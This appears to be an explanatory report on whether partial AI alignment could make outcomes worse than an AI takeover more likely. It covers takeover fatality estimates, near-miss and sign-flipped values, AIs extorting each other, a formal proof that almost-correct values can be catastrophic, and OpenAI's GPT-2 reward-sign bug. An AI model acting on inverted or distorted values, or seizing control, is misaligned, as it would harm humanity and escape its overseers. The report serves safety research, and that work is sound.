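# Can partial success at AI alignment make outcomes worse than failure more likely?

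## What partial success means, and which futures count as worse than failure

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Much of it aims to prevent one catastrophe, in which an AI far more capable than people acquires goals unrelated to theirs and takes control, and humanity dies out or loses its say over the future. This report calls that catastrophe "failure". Partial success is enough alignment to avert failure, but not enough to secure a good future. It might produce an AI whose values are almost right, or one that perfectly obeys a tyrannical owner. There is a small literature on whether some of these outcomes are worse than failure, much of it by writers whose main concern is suffering.

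Suppose a laboratory finds a training technique that lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 10%. Those ten percentage points move to worlds in which people keep some influence over AI. Suppose also that in most of those worlds people do well or at least get by. In a few, the AI has learned human values with a mistake in them, and it spends the resources of many star systems on minds that it takes to be happy but that are miserable. In a few others, it follows every order, and the orders come from someone who enjoys cruelty. If half a point out of the ten goes to worlds like these, then 5% of the averted probability has gone to outcomes worse than the takeover. That fraction is the diverted share, written λ. Anyone deciding whether to fund or deploy the technique needs a rough idea of λ and of how much worse those worlds are than the takeover would have been. How much worse they are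 depends heavily on what a takeover would be like and on what one values.

### Where the worry came from

By May 2012, a draft essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI design space near the FAI*, was arguing that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs that nobody tried to make friendly ("FAI" stood for friendly AI, one that shares human values). A commenter argued more precisely that as designs approach friendliness, they become potentially much worse for mankind than an AI that just kills us. Because human error makes it all but certain that an attempt will miss, the commenter said, it is not obvious that pushing toward friendly AI helps. Another commenter objected that this overestimated the engineers, who were far more likely to build an AI that just kills everyone than to get anywhere near the target. That objection still has some force, because the danger can arise only if the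 engineers are fairly competent.

Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment research group, raised the same matter in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that he hoped to learn from technical work, among other things, how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones in the space of possible minds, and how much extra effort it takes to get past them. The paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of an AI with goals unrelated to human values, turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to find the answer by armchair philosophy.

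The term "near miss" came into use for these cases soon afterward. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik refers readers to a 2014 explanation by David Althaus. Tomasik describes a near miss as an attempt to align an AI with human values that comes out mostly correct but slightly wrong, possibly with disastrous results. He warns that safety engineers use the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, for an accident that almost happened and hurt nobody. He also defines the term more generally, for people as well as machines, as a case where one agent tries to convey a goal to another, the goal changes slightly on the way, and the result is worse than if the first agent had never tried.

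Near misses are one of several routes to a terrible future. Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) sorted the ways an AI outcome might contain suffering into controlled AI gone bad, near misses, and uncontrolled AI. The first two presuppose some alignment, because controlled AI must take direction and a near miss requires that somebody tried to give the AI human values. Uncontrolled AI is the failure that alignment work is meant to prevent, and it may also contain suffering, which matters when comparing it with partial success.

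Such dangers are called s-risks, short for suffering risks. They are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering there has been on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes agential s-risks from natural ones. In agential s-risks, malevolent or vengeful agents gain powerful technology, or an AI creates suffering on purpose. In natural ones, suffering occurs because a future civilization gives little priority to preventing it, much as wild animals suffer today. An s-risk can come true in a future that many people would still call good on the whole. In a civilization of a trillion trillion people, for example, the suffering would be astronomical if one in a thousand lived in misery, even if everyone else were happy.

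Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for a "fate worse than death", meaning any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His Arbital page *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) advises designers to stay far away from any design that could produce such an outcome. He thinks these outcomes are rare because most simple goals, pursued without limit, would only kill us. To do worse, an AI has to single out particular, very bad states of the world and steer toward them, which is a much smaller target. He adds that this is how it seems "and we sure hope so", and he would make sacrifices to avoid even very small probabilities of such an outcome.

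Pablo, Gertler and Leo use a different definition in *Hellish existential catastrophe*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia. They require that a catastrophe both destroy humanity's long-term potential and create negative value on an astronomical scale, and they treat "hyperexistential" as a synonym. The two definitions agree as long as a universe of paperclips is worth about nothing. If that universe contains a great deal of suffering, the definitions differ, because a future can then meet the entry's definition and still be no worse than the paperclips.

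### Four classes of future

The comparative definition is the useful one for judging an intervention, because the alternative to partial success is failure, not an empty universe. Under this definition, futures fall into four classes, ranked from bad to good.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst future | A lasting future worse than failure | An AI fills the reachable galaxies with minds it wrongly counts as happy |
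| Failure | AI with unrelated goals takes control; humanity dies out or loses its say over the future | A paperclip maximizer, or an AI that keeps a few million people on a reservation |
| Flawed survival | Better than failure, far short of what was possible | People live long and rich lives under institutions that freeze the moral errors of the 2020s |
| Good future | Most of what was possible comes about | A free civilization that goes on correcting its mistakes and treats all its minds well |

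The classes rank futures by value, not by the kind of event that led to them, so the same kind of event can lead to futures in different rows. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a recent paper, warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make today's moral blind spots "durable features of the future". Locking in a mildly unfair tax code would result in flawed survival, but locking in indifference to the suffering of digital minds could produce a worst future if there were a great many of them, while the people in charge saw nothing wrong.

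Where flawed survival ends and a good future begins also depends on one's idea of utopia. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) is a forum post about the priorities of longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. In a comment on it, Rafael Ruiz separated "easygoing" from "fussy" ideas of utopia. On an easygoing view, a future of great human lives achieves most of the value that was possible, so survival is nearly enough. On a fussy view, the best use of the cosmos is quite specific, and civilization will probably miss it even if it survives. In reply, Hutchinson recalled an argument she attributes to Ben Garfinkel, that the gap between utopia and default survival might be much larger than the gap between default survival and nonexistence. Someone who accepts this will count most of the worlds that an intervention saves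 as flawed survival, so the intervention has less good to set against whatever probability it shifts to worst futures.

### What failure would be like

Hardly anyone who has written about AI takeovers in detail expects one to leave a dead and silent universe, so there is little reason to give failure a value of zero and measure every other outcome from there.

In May 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote in comments on Hutchinson's post that in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, the human species continues, and that in essentially all of them AI still spreads to the stars. On this view, there will almost certainly be a future, and AI safety concerns who guides it. Asked to elaborate, he put the chance that the species survives past 2100, given disempowerment, at more than 50% and perhaps 80% or higher. His main reason is that keeping the species alive would take a small fraction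 of the resources current civilization uses, which are themselves only about one part in ten trillion of those in the solar system. Since an AI does not need to kill everyone to gain power, it is enough for human survival if a tiny share of AIs care slightly about keeping people alive, whether from real concern, from nostalgia, to honor promises made to human allies, or to run experiments on humans. If the motive were experiments, survival would not obviously be good for the people kept alive.

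In reply, Tristan Katz objected that "most worlds" has to mean the most likely worlds, and that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Another commenter, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill but found it more plausible that a takeover would kill under 5% or over 95% of people than anything like 35%. Lucas Tucker asked whether, if MacAskill is right, AI safety is more about empowering the right people than about aligning any particular technology. His question matters for partial success because how much good an obedient AI does depends on who gives it orders.

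Ryan Greenblatt's estimate lies between MacAskill's and the pessimists'. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. An AI economy expanding at full speed would destroy the human habitat. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs have at least a slight motive to spare people, either because they care a little or because someone else, such as aliens they later meet, would compensate them. He allows a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, for example because rival AIs are racing and cannot coordinate, which leaves roughly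 a 70% chance that small motives exist and suffice. After some further adjustments, he puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. The rest of the extinction risk comes from killing during the takeover itself (about 5%) and from AIs that actively want people dead (about 4%).

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone by consuming the Earth's resources for some other goal. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum essay, likewise argues that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all of it that came from Earth. Much of this dispute depends on what it means to care slightly. A person who cares slightly about songbirds will spend a billionth of their income on them without noticing.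 An AI that values things strictly in proportion to the matter they occupy will compare the Earth with whatever else it could build using the same resources, and even a billionth of the reachable universe is enough to build a great deal. Nobody has shown which kind of mind machine learning would produce in a superintelligence, and confident estimates on either side seem premature.

Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements over his figures should change anyone's plans, since humanity loses the future in every case. That is fair for someone deciding whether to work on takeover, but less so for someone asking which outcomes are worse than takeover. His count of the dead also includes people whom an AI alters against their will in ways they would consider as bad as death or worse, and he mentions that someone might harm humans to carry out a threat. So a takeover can itself lead to one of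 the worst futures, and those futures are possible even if nobody does any alignment work.

A future without humans could also contain suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik argues that an AI indifferent to us would probably create sentient minds as a by-product of its work. It would need robot workers and virtual scientists, some of whose internal processes might suffer, and it might run detailed simulations of brains and ecosystems for research, without anything like anesthesia. To compare this with a future under human values, he uses scores he calls made up, with negative numbers for suffering. The uncontrolled AI gets −20 for suffering subprocesses, −80 for experiments, −10 for bizarre behavior and −100 for the chance that it finds a way to enlarge the physical universe, for a total of −210. The human-inspired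 AI scores better on experiments (−60), because people have some empathy. It scores worse elsewhere, chiefly because of simulations that people would want for their own sake, such as violent games with conscious characters (−100), and sadists with computing power (−15). With the smaller items and a credit of 50 for unforeseen ways of reducing suffering, its total is about −228.

The two totals are close only because of very speculative entries. Without the items for unknown physics and unforeseen discoveries on both sides, the uncontrolled AI scores −110 against about −208. Tomasik says the analysis has huge error bars, but it is still useful because it makes the benchmark for failure negative. If failure scores −210, a future that scores −150 is dreadful but still an improvement. Neither total includes near misses, and in his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik declines to say whether near-miss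 AIs are worse overall than indifferent ones. A near-miss AI might at least have learned that people want to avoid the very worst agonies, while a paperclip maximizer would have no such inhibition.

### How the ranking depends on values

A classical utilitarian counts happiness and suffering equally, no matter who experiences them or when. On most such accounts, a good future could hold so many happy lives that securing it matters more than anything else. A view of this kind is upside-focused, meaning that in practice it implies we should work mainly to bring about very good futures. A downside-focused view implies in practice that we should work mainly to make bad things less likely. Which label fits a view depends partly on forecasts, because the labels describe what the view implies we should do given the facts. A classical utilitarian who became convinced that the future would be mostly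 misery, and that nobody could change that, would become downside-focused without changing their values.

On an upside-focused view, the largest acceptable diverted share depends on how good survival is and how bad failure is. If a good future is worth +100, a worst future −100 and failure 0, and every saved world that escapes the worst class is good, an intervention raises expected value as long as the diverted share, λ, is below one half. Now suppose, with the fussy utilitarian, that the saved worlds are flawed survival worth only +5. The intervention then gains 5 with probability 1 − λ and loses 100 with probability λ, so it breaks even at λ = 5/105, or about 4.8%. The laboratory's technique, with its diverted share of 5%, slightly lowers expected value. But if failure involves enough suffering to be worth −10, flawed survival gains 15 and a worst future loses only 90, so the break-even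 share rises to 15/105, or about 14%. The same technique now raises expected value because the failure it prevents is worse.

Suffering-focused ethics, the main family of downside-focused views, holds that preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. In its strictest form, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Happy people then add nothing to a future's value, and a good future is better than failure only to the extent that it contains less suffering. Tomasik describes a further asymmetry in the Reducing Suffering essay. If an AI pursues the opposite of someone's goal, the loss is small when the goal was to maximize something now rare, but can be almost total when the goal was to minimize it. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Then a chance greater than one in a million that an AI reverses concern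 about suffering and maximizes suffering instead would outweigh the whole benefit of having that concern in the world. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not claim that concern for suffering is harmful on balance.

This does not mean that suffering-focused people should be content to let an AI take over. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that extinction outcomes differ greatly in how much suffering they contain. An AI that killed humanity would probably go on to colonize space for its own purposes, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave no one to build the simulations. For this reason Tomasik, who expects space colonization to increase suffering, favors alignment research over work on reducing extinction risks from nanotechnology or biotechnology.

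Most people hold neither view. They care about themselves, their children and the other people now alive, and much less about minds that might exist in a distant galaxy in a billion years. For them, which futures count as worse than failure depends almost entirely on the dispute over what failure looks like, and the more optimistic they are about takeover, the more futures count as worse than it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right and a takeover kills everyone, only fates worse than death are worse than failure. If MacAskill is right, many more futures could be. He thinks that in most scenarios where humanity is disempowered, people in general feel fairly fine about it. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity could give people about as good a life as the resources it set aside for them allowed. An ordinary dictatorship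 that never ends could be worse than that.

The question is therefore pressing for anyone with a downside-focused view, for fussy utilitarians who expect most saved worlds to be mediocre, and for people who care about those now alive and think a takeover would be gentle. It matters little to an easygoing utilitarian, who could accept a diverted share approaching one half, or to someone who believes an uncontrolled AI would create about as much suffering as any future realistically could, since little would then fall below the benchmark. It doesn't arise for anyone who thinks nothing is worse than the end of humanity and expects failure to cause it, because their class of worst futures is empty. Everyone else has to allow for some λ above zero. An intervention that makes worst futures more likely on balance cannot dominate doing nothing, because to dominate it must be at least as likely to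 reach every level of value.

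## How almost-correct values could do more harm than alien ones

An AI that cares only about paperclips has nothing to gain from suffering as such. Any suffering it causes is a by-product of the simulations it runs and the worker minds it builds, which compete with paperclips for resources. The Foundational Research Institute inferred in its 2016 report that a true maximizer might devote few resources to them. An AI with almost-correct values, however, sets out to create or look after minds. If it is wrong about what is good for them, it will apply the mistake to everything within its reach.

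The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide makes a related point about errors in training. Most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most failed attempts at alignment will not produce an AI that tries to increase it. An attempt that almost succeeds makes the AI's decisions depend on suffering, and one more error can then lead the AI to increase suffering instead of reducing it.

### A reversed sign

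In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls the simplest case SignFlip. Suppose an AI contains a perfect copy of humanity's utility function V, which scores every possible world by how good people would find it, and its operators tell it to maximize V. Then a cosmic ray hits the computer's memory and turns a plus into a minus, and the AI maximizes −V. The world that scores highest on −V scores lowest on V, so the AI now works toward what people would judge to be the worst outcome it can reach.

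Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic, but in it, the more completely V captures what people care about, the worse the reversed AI will be. For example, the AI has no reason to torment insects if V ignores them because most people do, but it has one if campaigners have persuaded people to care about them.

Error-correcting memory guards against cosmic rays. Human slips are harder to rule out, though independent teams could each write the function and compare results. Tomasik's example of such a slip comes from the 2016 American election. A fraudulent email told John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, that hackers had tried to get into his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether the email was genuine, and Charles Delavan answered that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password at once. The hackers got in, which would not have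 happened if Delavan had replied with gibberish. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

Opinions differ widely on how likely such a slip is to produce a monstrous AI. OpenAI once flipped a sign while training a version of its language model GPT-2, which prompted the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. One participant argued that an AI that starts out knowing nothing and learns from the negative of the intended objective would most likely fail to learn at all, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. Another participant, partly persuaded, lowered their estimate of such a catastrophe from roughly 1 in 3,000 to roughly 1 in 30,000. The remaining worries were that an AI might learn faster than people expect, that those in charge might be grossly negligent, or that the AI might never go through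 a stage of being both misaligned and stupid.

The lower figure applies only to a blank-slate AI. The participant who gave it conceded that a sign error would be more plausible if engineers inserted a written goal into a system that already knew a great deal, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Developers now give a model most of its abilities first, by training it on huge amounts of text, and shape its behavior afterward. They do this through further training rather than by inserting a formula, so they still have many chances to notice that something has gone wrong. Another reassurance in the thread was that a reversed AI could not hide its values because deception takes time to learn, but this is weaker for a model that is already capable when developers begin shaping its behavior.

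These probabilities matter because, in Tomasik's calculation, the break-even probability of reversal is one in a million when the baseline is a millionth (10⁻⁶) of the possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent no more than that millionth, while a reversed one would add almost all the rest. At a reversal probability of 1 in 30,000, the expected harm would be about 33 times the greatest possible benefit.

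The result depends on the assumed baseline. If the default future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the break-even probability would be 1 in 1,000, and a risk of 1 in 30,000 would be easily worth taking. The calculation also covers only the decision whether to give an AI an aversion to suffering, not the other effects of alignment. Tomasik suspects that concern about suffering does good overall among people who can research such questions, but he is less sure that anyone should try to build it into an AI.

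### A wrong idea of a happy mind

Tomasik considers his other example, MisconfiguredMinds, slightly more realistic. In it, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates creatures with abnormal brains who suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The Foundational Research Institute had described much the same case in 2016, called "miserable creatures", in which programming mistakes or loopholes turn conditions meant to be good for some kind of being into bad ones.

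This scenario would involve far less suffering per unit of matter than SignFlip, because the AI does not aim at suffering. But safeguards against slips would help less, because there is no misplaced minus sign for a second team to find and everything is going well by the AI's own measure.

As with SignFlip, broader compassion can make the outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's admittedly crude estimate, an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Many animal advocates think a cow counts for more than a twenty-eighth of a human. If they persuade the AI's designers of this and the AI then gets happiness wrong, it fills the universe with miserable cows. By the advocates' standards, that universe contains more suffering than one full of miserable people.

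Which values are safest depends on the error. A utilitarian AI that counted only happiness would be fairly harmless if its sign were reversed, since it would only prevent happiness. But with the correct sign, it would want to create as many happy minds as possible, which would be disastrous if it built them badly. An AI that counted only suffering would avoid that danger because it would not set out to create happy minds, but with its sign reversed it would maximize suffering, which is as bad as an outcome could be. Classical utilitarianism counts both, so it is exposed to both errors.

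People already make similar mistakes. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy, so hunters trap birds to sell to them for release, then wait nearby to trap the birds again. This business exists only because people care about the birds. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, but he doubts that the same must be true of an AI, whose mistakes could be much larger.

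### Threats against an AI that cares

Harm can also occur when an AI's values are exactly right. Suppose the AI maximizes V, with the correct sign, and shares the universe with another powerful agent that wants something from it. Yudkowsky points out on Arbital that the other agent's most effective threat is to create the worst possible world according to V. If the AI gives in to threats, others have a reason to make them, and someone may eventually carry one out. A paperclip maximizer is open to extortion too, but the obvious way to threaten it is to destroy paperclips.

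The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide treats this as part of a wider danger of conflict between AIs. AIs that fail to reach a compromise may create something terrible as a tactic, even though none of them wants it for its own sake, and all end up worse off. Such conflict requires at least two very powerful agents. If a single AI takes control of everything before any rival appears, only aliens could threaten it.

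### The hump-shaped curve

Tomasik combines the near-miss cases in a curve that plots the risk of a near miss against the amount of alignment research. He models it on the Laffer curve from economics, in which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. With no research, the AI has goals like the paperclip maximizer's, and the risk is basically zero because nobody tried to give it human values. As research increases, the risk rises to a peak, then falls to zero when research is perfect. Whether a little more research makes a near miss more or less likely therefore depends on which side of the peak the world is on, and Tomasik does not claim to know.

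The slope of this curve determines how much near misses contribute to the diverted share. Suppose the laboratory's technique, which lowers the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points, raises the chance of a disastrous near miss from 1% to 1.5%. Near misses then add 5% to λ. Past the peak, the same technique might lower the chance of a disastrous near miss from 1.5% to 1.2%. Near misses would then contribute −3%, so the technique would have no downside from near misses.

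The curve covers only near misses. It leaves out suffering as a by-product of alien goals, which belongs at the left end, where the curve is at zero. It also leaves out two dangers that remain at the right end. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* stresses the danger that an AI might cause suffering by faithfully serving people who care little about it. Extortion also remains possible.

Tomasik leaves open whether near-miss AIs are worse overall. He adds that such an AI might misunderstand sentience and so create far fewer sentient beings than a perfectly aligned one would, which could mean less suffering. But he thinks AIs close to SignFlip could be devastating enough to decide the comparison even if they are very unlikely.

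In the same essay, he suggests a crude model in which near-miss values are human values plus random noise. Noise is a very different error from a reversed sign, and the argument depends a good deal on which one to expect.

### What Cross and colleagues proved

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies almost-correct values mathematically. In its model, researchers train a powerful AI. People give each possible state of the world a value f, and the AI gives it a value g. The researchers cannot ensure that g equals f, but they can require g to meet some standard of similarity to f, called a proxy condition. If g meets this condition, they deploy the AI and let it optimize the world.

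An AI's values count as catastrophic if the expected value of the world to people falls to that of the worst possible state as the AI's power to optimize grows without limit. The definition is strict because this must happen from any starting point and with any optimization method.

In the simplest version, there are N possible states, values run from 0 to 1, and the proxy condition is that people's values f and the AI's values g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 applies when people consider no state perfect, so that f is below 1 everywhere, and do not value all states equally. Catastrophic values can then meet the condition exactly when β is at least 1/N. If β is smaller, g cannot differ from f on even one state, so the two are identical. If β is 1/N or more, g can assign the value 1 to the state people like least and match f on all the others, which makes that state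 the AI's favorite.

Theorem 4.2 allows for perfect states, provided that f takes at least three different values. If K states are perfect, catastrophic values can meet the condition exactly when β is at least (K + 1)/N. The AI has to be wrong about every perfect state, because any that it valued correctly would be among its favorites. It also has to be wrong about at least one other state. The more states count as perfect, then, the more errors a catastrophe requires. With a million states, ten thousand of them perfect, the AI would have to be wrong about at least 10,001, or just over 1%.

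Cross and colleagues illustrate Theorem 4.1 with a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and an AI controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight. A needless turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash. The table shows the human and catastrophic values from the paper, along with the values the AI would have if the human ones were reversed.

| Outcome | Human value | Catastrophic AI | Reversed sign |
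|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The catastrophic AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes but still crashes the trains. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, and twenty would have more than a million. The researchers could rule out catastrophe only by making sure the AI was right about every setting.

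The paper then considers two richer frameworks. In one, the possible states form a continuous space, and the proxy condition is that f and g rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. Catastrophic values can satisfy this condition however strict it is, because g can follow f closely everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst point. In the other, the AI cares about the same things as people, always prefers more of each, and differs only in how it trades them off. It will always improve one thing if it can do so without reducing the others, but it may choose a balance that people hate, as in a restaurant that serves as many meals as possible and satisfies no one. Total catastrophe is possible here only if the set of feasible outcomes has an unusual shape.

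"Catastrophic" here means the worst of the available states. If that state is human extinction, catastrophic values lead to failure. They lead to a worst future only if some available state is worse than failure and is the worst by human standards.

More importantly, the theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely they are. Cross and colleagues call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strong proxy condition. Calculating a probability would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. An obvious assumption would be that training favors simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make the probability of any given function almost anything.

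### Scattered errors and reversed ones

In the railway example, suppose training gives the AI human values, except that one outcome, chosen at random, gets a new value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The crash becomes the AI's favorite only if it is the outcome chosen, which has a probability of 1/4, and its new value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 0.1. The probability of both is 2.5%. The probability that the crash is the AI's favorite is 25% for an alien AI, whose four values are all drawn at random, and 100% for an AI whose values have the sign reversed.

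So an AI with a single scattered error is a tenth as likely as an alien one to crash the trains. It also achieves a higher human value on average, 0.825 against 0.5. Near misses are worse than alien values only if enough of them invert values instead of scattering them. Reversals have to make up about 23% of near misses before near misses cause more crashes than alien values do, and about 39% before near misses are worse on average.

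In a larger world, the gap between these two thresholds is wider. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, one of which is the worst. An alien AI picks that setting only about once in a thousand times, so if even one near miss in a thousand is a reversal, a near miss is more likely than an alien AI to produce the worst setting. The threshold for near misses being worse on average hardly changes, staying around 40% if a typical setting is worth 0.5. Rare reversals therefore matter most to someone who thinks the worst future is enormously worse than a typical one. The actual universe has vastly more than 1,024 possible states, and an AI choosing among them at random would almost never produce a hell.

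In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI is mistaken about what happiness is. The mistake raises the value it gives to every world that contains the malformed minds, and most of all to the worlds with the most of them, so it is neither a reversal of the AI's values nor an error about one random state. An AI that searches for the highest score will choose the worlds with the most malformed minds. How often training produces mistaken concepts of this kind, as opposed to random noise, depends on actual AI systems and can't be determined from the railway.

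### Is the world already past the dangerous stretch?

In October 2021, Michael St. Jules raised this worry in an Effective Altruism Forum post whose title begins *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and declared a conflict of interest, replied that an AI might (A) try to do what a human wants, (B) try to do something weirdly and vaguely related to that, or (C) have a totally random goal. He agreed that (C) might involve less suffering than (B), but did not think (C) was likely even without alignment researchers. He argued that everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they want, and that the obvious techniques are good enough to get from (C) to (B), but not from (B) to (A). Alignment researchers therefore contribute progress from (B) toward (A), which he thought reduced both s-risks and the risk of extinction.

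Byrnes compares this to throwing darts. The bullseye is worth many points, some other parts of the board have large negative scores, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. A player who would otherwise miss the board might do worse with slightly better aim. Byrnes expects AI developers to hit the board by default, so he thinks better aim would help them. He accepts that Tomasik's curve has a hump but thinks the world will be past the top of it without special effort.

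St. Jules was not convinced, because he saw a continuum from (C) to (A) with no clear point at which the effect of safety work should reverse. If work near (C) can increase suffering by making an AI more interested in sentient beings, work near (A) might too, since a better-aligned AI could create many more of them or get into conflicts over them. He thought that even someone guaranteed to hit the board might not reduce s-risks by aiming closer to the bullseye.

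This objection has some force, but the two ends still differ. Near (C), a little more alignment may give an AI its first interest in minds. An AI near (A) already has that interest, and further work also corrects its mistakes about what minds need. Byrnes's starting point is the weaker part of his case, because he limited it to the type of AI he considered most likely. He said that another type might pursue something like an all-white field of view even after reasonable efforts to prevent it. If systems of that type are common, many developers will end up with AIs whose values are nowhere near the ones they intended.

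By the end, Byrnes and St. Jules agreed on more than it first seemed. Byrnes granted that an AI with the full range of human values carries two dangers that other AIs do not, sign errors and threats from rival AIs. But he pointed out that safety research includes asking whether anyone should build such an AI, and might lead to a strong recommendation against it. He thought most technical safety research is helpful according to some plausible views and harmful according to none, whereas he understood St. Jules to think that almost all of it is helpful according to some views and harmful according to others.

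### How much it takes to specify a hell

Another objection is that someone could create a suffering maximizer by accident only within a very narrow range of technical ability. On this view, alignment is like writing human preferences into an AI bit by bit, and better techniques can write more bits. A perfect world takes many thousands of bits to specify, and a hell takes about as many because it is the same request with the sign flipped. Anyone with tools good enough to build a hell could therefore almost certainly build a utopia. With worse tools, they would produce an AI that has more or less random preferences and kills everyone quickly.

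This is a good argument against stumbling on the exact opposite of human values while knowing little about them. It does less to rule out SignFlip, in which the engineers get every bit right except one. Safety then depends on whether people who can do the hard part also check the easy part, which they probably will. The argument is weakest against MisconfiguredMinds. An AI may produce a future worse than failure if it has a rough idea of what a mind is, a poor idea of what makes one happy, and a drive to make as many as it can. Specifying that takes far fewer bits than specifying utopia or its exact opposite. The argument also assumes that an AI with part of human values is as deadly as one with none, so people who believe that rough alignment is enough to keep humanity alive cannot rely on it.

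A related objection is that failed alignment mostly ends in extinction. An AI might learn to pursue a proxy, such as keeping its reward signal switched on, or some process inside it might take over with goals of its own. Either way, the AI would have little reason to keep people alive, because "person" is a complicated concept and the AI's goal is unlikely to depend on it. So if humanity survives, alignment probably succeeded. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of success, and people survive all of the successes and 5% of the failures. People then survive with an aligned AI in 20% of cases and with a misaligned one in 4%, so the AI is misaligned in only one sixth of the cases where they survive.

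The reply is that full alignment is a tiny target, surrounded by a region of almost-aligned values where the AI keeps people alive but deprives them of something important. If the chance of complete success is 1% instead of 20%, the same calculation makes the AI misaligned in about 83% of the worlds where people survive. Raising the survival rate also increases this share. With a 20% chance of success and MacAskill's guess that people survive at least half of all takeovers, it is two thirds or more. Life under a misaligned AI may still be pleasant enough, and extinction does not rule out suffering, since an AI can kill everyone now alive and then create miserable minds. How bad the surrounding region is depends on how good a life can be with one or two important parts missing. People who think a life without freedom or friendship is still worth living will count most of the region as flawed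 survival, while those who think such a loss ruins everything else will count much of it as worse than extinction.

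## What trained models show about inverted and distorted values

Whether near misses are worse than alien values depends largely on how often training inverts an AI's values rather than introducing scattered errors. Language models provide some evidence, because developers have trained them on faulty signals, first by accident and later on purpose.

### A reward with its sign reversed

The accident happened at OpenAI in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe training a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a style that people liked, such as a positive one. People picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 earned a reward for text that the second model rated highly. Chasing ratings alone leads to incoherent text, so the researchers added a penalty for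 straying from ordinary language. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the predicted human rating, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

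A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their explanation fits the formula if "the reward" means the whole of R. Flipping all of R turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from ordinary language, so the model would learn to produce gibberish. Flipping the penalty a second time restores it, leaving only the human ratings reversed.

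| Training signal | What it rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| r − β·KL (intended) | High ratings, ordinary language | Fluent text that people like |
| −r + β·KL (all of R reversed) | Low ratings, strange language | Gibberish |
| −r − β·KL (the actual bug) | Low ratings, ordinary language | Fluent text of the kind people rate worst |

The intended signal pushes the probability of each continuation toward ρ(y|x) × exp(r/β), scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The bug changes this to ρ(y|x) × exp(−r/β). Suppose β is 1 and the original model assigns equal probability to two continuations, one rated 2 and the other rated −2. Correct training makes the first about 55 times as common as the second, and the bug reverses that ratio. A string of random letters stays extremely rare in both cases.

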